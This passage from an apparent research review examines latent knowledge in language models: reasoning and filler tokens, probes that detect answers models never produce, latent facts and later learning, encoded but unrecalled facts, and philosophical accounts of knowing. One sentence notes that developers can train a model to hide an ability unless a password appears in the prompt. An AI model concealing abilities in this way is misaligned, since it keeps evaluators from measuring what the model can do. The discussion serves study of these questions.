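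Part of the gain does not depend on what the model writes. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the phrase only once helped less. The extra tokens seem to let the model do more computation. However, very long filler was counterproductive, and no amount of filler raised accuracy as much as real reasoning did.

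The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the reasoning, deleted any statement that answered the question, and gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. The filter left in other mentions of the answer, so some lists may have contained the right name in another context, but any such mention came from the model's own recall. Such recall can also mislead the model, and reasoning that contained false facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

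Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained a model to search its memory in this way. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented facts, gave it a few examples of suitable reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward right answers. The model became good at combining facts. If it had learned that one invented category belongs to another and that the second has some property, it could infer that the first has it too, about as well as when the prompt contained all the training documents. It also did well on a second set of facts that were not used in the reasoning training, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

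Strict reversals remained difficult. On the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts. The reasoning model did clearly better, but still much worse than a model with the documents in its prompt. When asked who swam with the mythical Kraken, the reasoning model recalled one celebrity after another, along with what each was known for, and looked for a match. A person could carry out the same search through a list with forward questions. The search fails if the right name never comes up or if the model misremembers the description. The researchers had also made the search easier by training the model to produce random names from the set.

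Reinforcement learning might have taught the model some answers, because rewarded reasoning can mention facts reserved for the test. Chaudhry and colleagues guarded against this in the category experiment by marking the two sets of facts with different prefixes. They did not do this in the celebrity experiment, but they consider leakage unlikely there because single-attempt scores were close to those for strict reversals in the category experiment.

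### Recognising an answer that the model never produces

All these tests require the model to produce the answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked instead how well it can tell right answers from wrong ones. For a question q and a method S of scoring answers, they define the model's knowledge as

K = the share of pairs (a, ã) for which S(q, a) > S(q, ã),

where a is a right answer and ã a plausible wrong one. Some scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities, and others may use its activations. The model has hidden knowledge if a method that uses the activations gives a clearly higher K than any method that uses only the outputs.

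The study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They scored each answer with a linear probe on the model's activations after the model had read the question and the answer. They trained the probe on other questions because its parameters must not depend on the facts in the test.

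One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
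| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is right | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

On average, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best output-only method (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count, which required that no wording of the right answer had appeared and that its probability was below 1%.

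Adding the right answer to the list does not by itself break the condition, because the researchers do not mark it as added when they give the list to the probe. But it is the only candidate the model did not write, so a probe that scored such answers higher could rank it first for that reason alone. The probe's training makes this unlikely, because the right answers it was trained on were ones the model had given as its first choice. Researchers could check this directly by adding wrong answers that the model never wrote.

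Sampling answers to an ordinary question does not elicit these facts, but a query that includes the candidate answer, as in CCS, can. The model may assess Volvo Buses as an answer only once it reads the name. Someone who doesn't know the answer would therefore have to try each candidate. That is feasible for bus manufacturers, but as Gekhman and colleagues note, a question about someone's spouse has about eight billion candidates.

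The probe can help only when the right answer is among the samples. The models' first-choice answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Adding the right answer where it was missing raised it to 32.0%. The last 8.3 points come from questions where the probe scored the right answer highest but sampling had not produced it.

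### Occasional right answers and later learning

A measure that takes less compute counts a fact as latent if the model gets it right at least occasionally. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (January 2026), Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. They called a fact latent if at least one of 50 samples was right, and then fine-tuned the model on all 800 pairs of terms and identifiers.

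After 20 passes through the data, the model had learned 98.4% of the latent facts and 69.7% of the others. The latent facts took 2.9 passes on average, and the others took 11.4. At a typical point in training, a latent fact that the model had not yet learned was about 2.6 times as likely to be learned next as one of the others, after adjusting for how often the term and its identifier appear in the medical literature.

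One right answer in 50 could be luck, and only someone who already knows the answer can pick it out. The averages imply that roughly 60 of the 800 terms counted as latent. Random guesses among the ontology's 18,961 identifiers would have produced about two such terms, though a model that favours common identifiers would do somewhat better. The faster learning is further evidence that the correct answers reflect something in the weights.

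The final accuracy, however, is almost no evidence of prior knowledge, because the training data contained the identifiers. The model also learned most of the facts that it had never got right in 50 samples. In a second experiment, which comes closer to the condition, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a different ontology and tested it on others that they had withheld. Of the 379 withheld terms that the model initially got wrong, it later got 5.8% right, and it was more likely to do so for latent terms. Even that figure is generous, because a term counted as right if the model answered correctly after any one of the 20 passes.

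### How much recent models fail to recall

*From Storage to Access* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that researchers increasingly treat wrong answers to factual questions as failures of access rather than storage. The largest measurement of this in recent models, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the article's text that precedes it, and as known only if the model usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in the direction of the article and two in reverse.

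The GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning, or 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly. Stronger models have appeared since, so these shares may have changed.

Direct recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, close to the 99.5% for the most-visited ones. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

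The test for encoding gives the model a passage of about 100 words that leads up to the answer. Calderon and colleagues removed facts that seemed guessable, but such a passage can still narrow the possibilities, so some encoded facts may be good inferences from the context. By contrast, the test for knowing is strict, because a model fails it by missing any one of the four questions. Every fact they describe as encoded but not recalled was elicited by the article's own text, which is itself a query. The study is therefore strong evidence that ordinary questions fail to elicit many encoded facts, but it contains no examples of facts that no query elicits.

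Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. A simpler explanation is that, because the options contain the name, the model can recall the forward fact about each option and pick the one that fits, without any link from the description back to the name.

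Developers can also train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a particular password. Ordinary questions will then fail to elicit the ability, even though a query containing the password would succeed.

### A value that guides behaviour but never reaches a report

The strongest claim that some knowledge cannot be elicited requires a fact that stays hidden whatever anyone asks and however they train the model. The best candidate is a value that affects a model's behavior but that the model can never report. For example, Karvonen's chess model estimates the players' skill but outputs only chess moves, so no input will make it state a rating. The estimate is a good candidate for knowledge by ARC's criteria, because it tracks something real and so improves the model's predictions. But if knowing requires a disposition to give the right answer when asked, the model does not know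 how good the players are.

The causal verdict is too broad as a general account of knowledge. A healthy person depends on her pancreas to track her blood glucose and release insulin accordingly, but she doesn't know her glucose level. A state can play the right causal role in one component without being available to the system as a whole. This matters less to someone who only wants the information. For example, a doctor who needs the glucose level takes a blood sample instead of asking the patient.

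The dispositional account is too strict if only statements count as answers. The chess model would then know nothing about skill merely because its vocabulary contains no ratings. Stalnaker's version avoids this problem because it concerns what someone is inclined to do. On Ryle's view, whether the model knows then depends on how widely its estimate of skill affects its behaviour. An estimate that alters one kind of move in one kind of position supports few of the tendencies that make up a belief, fewer than one the model uses throughout the game.

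There is also a more general reply, that an effect on behaviour is itself a kind of answer. Let b(x, z) be the model's output for input x when the value is z. If the value guides behaviour at all, there must be some input x and two values z and z′ for which

b(x, z) ≠ b(x, z′).

That input is a query that distinguishes the two values. For example, a researcher could find a position in which weak players usually take a pawn and strong players don't, and see which move the model predicts. If no such input exists, the value never affects the output, so it would not count as knowledge under the causal criterion either. In principle, then, some query can elicit anything that guides a model's behaviour.

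The reply faces two practical difficulties. First, the query has to leave the value in place. Text added later cannot change the earlier activations, but the model may not use them when it processes that text. Second, a chess position has to arise from a sequence of moves, and those moves may change the model's estimate of the players.

The other difficulty is that someone has to interpret the behaviour. The predicted move reveals the estimate only to a person who knows that taking the pawn indicates a weak player. If the researcher used the answer to choose that interpretation, the choice would supply the answer, just as the choice of a prompt can, and a choice among 1,024 interpretations can again convey 10 bits. The researcher therefore has to establish the interpretation using other cases, such as games between players with known ratings. If people cannot establish the value in any case,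 they cannot do this, and the model's behaviour might depend on the answer to a question without anyone being able to read the answer from it.

This makes the strongest claim very hard to test. Activation patching can show that some activations affect the output without showing what they represent. To show that they represent a particular fact, a researcher has to compare them, or their effects, with that fact, and a successful comparison is already a way of reading the fact from the model. No experiment could therefore confirm a specific example of a fact that nothing elicits, so the lack of confirmed examples is not evidence that none exist.
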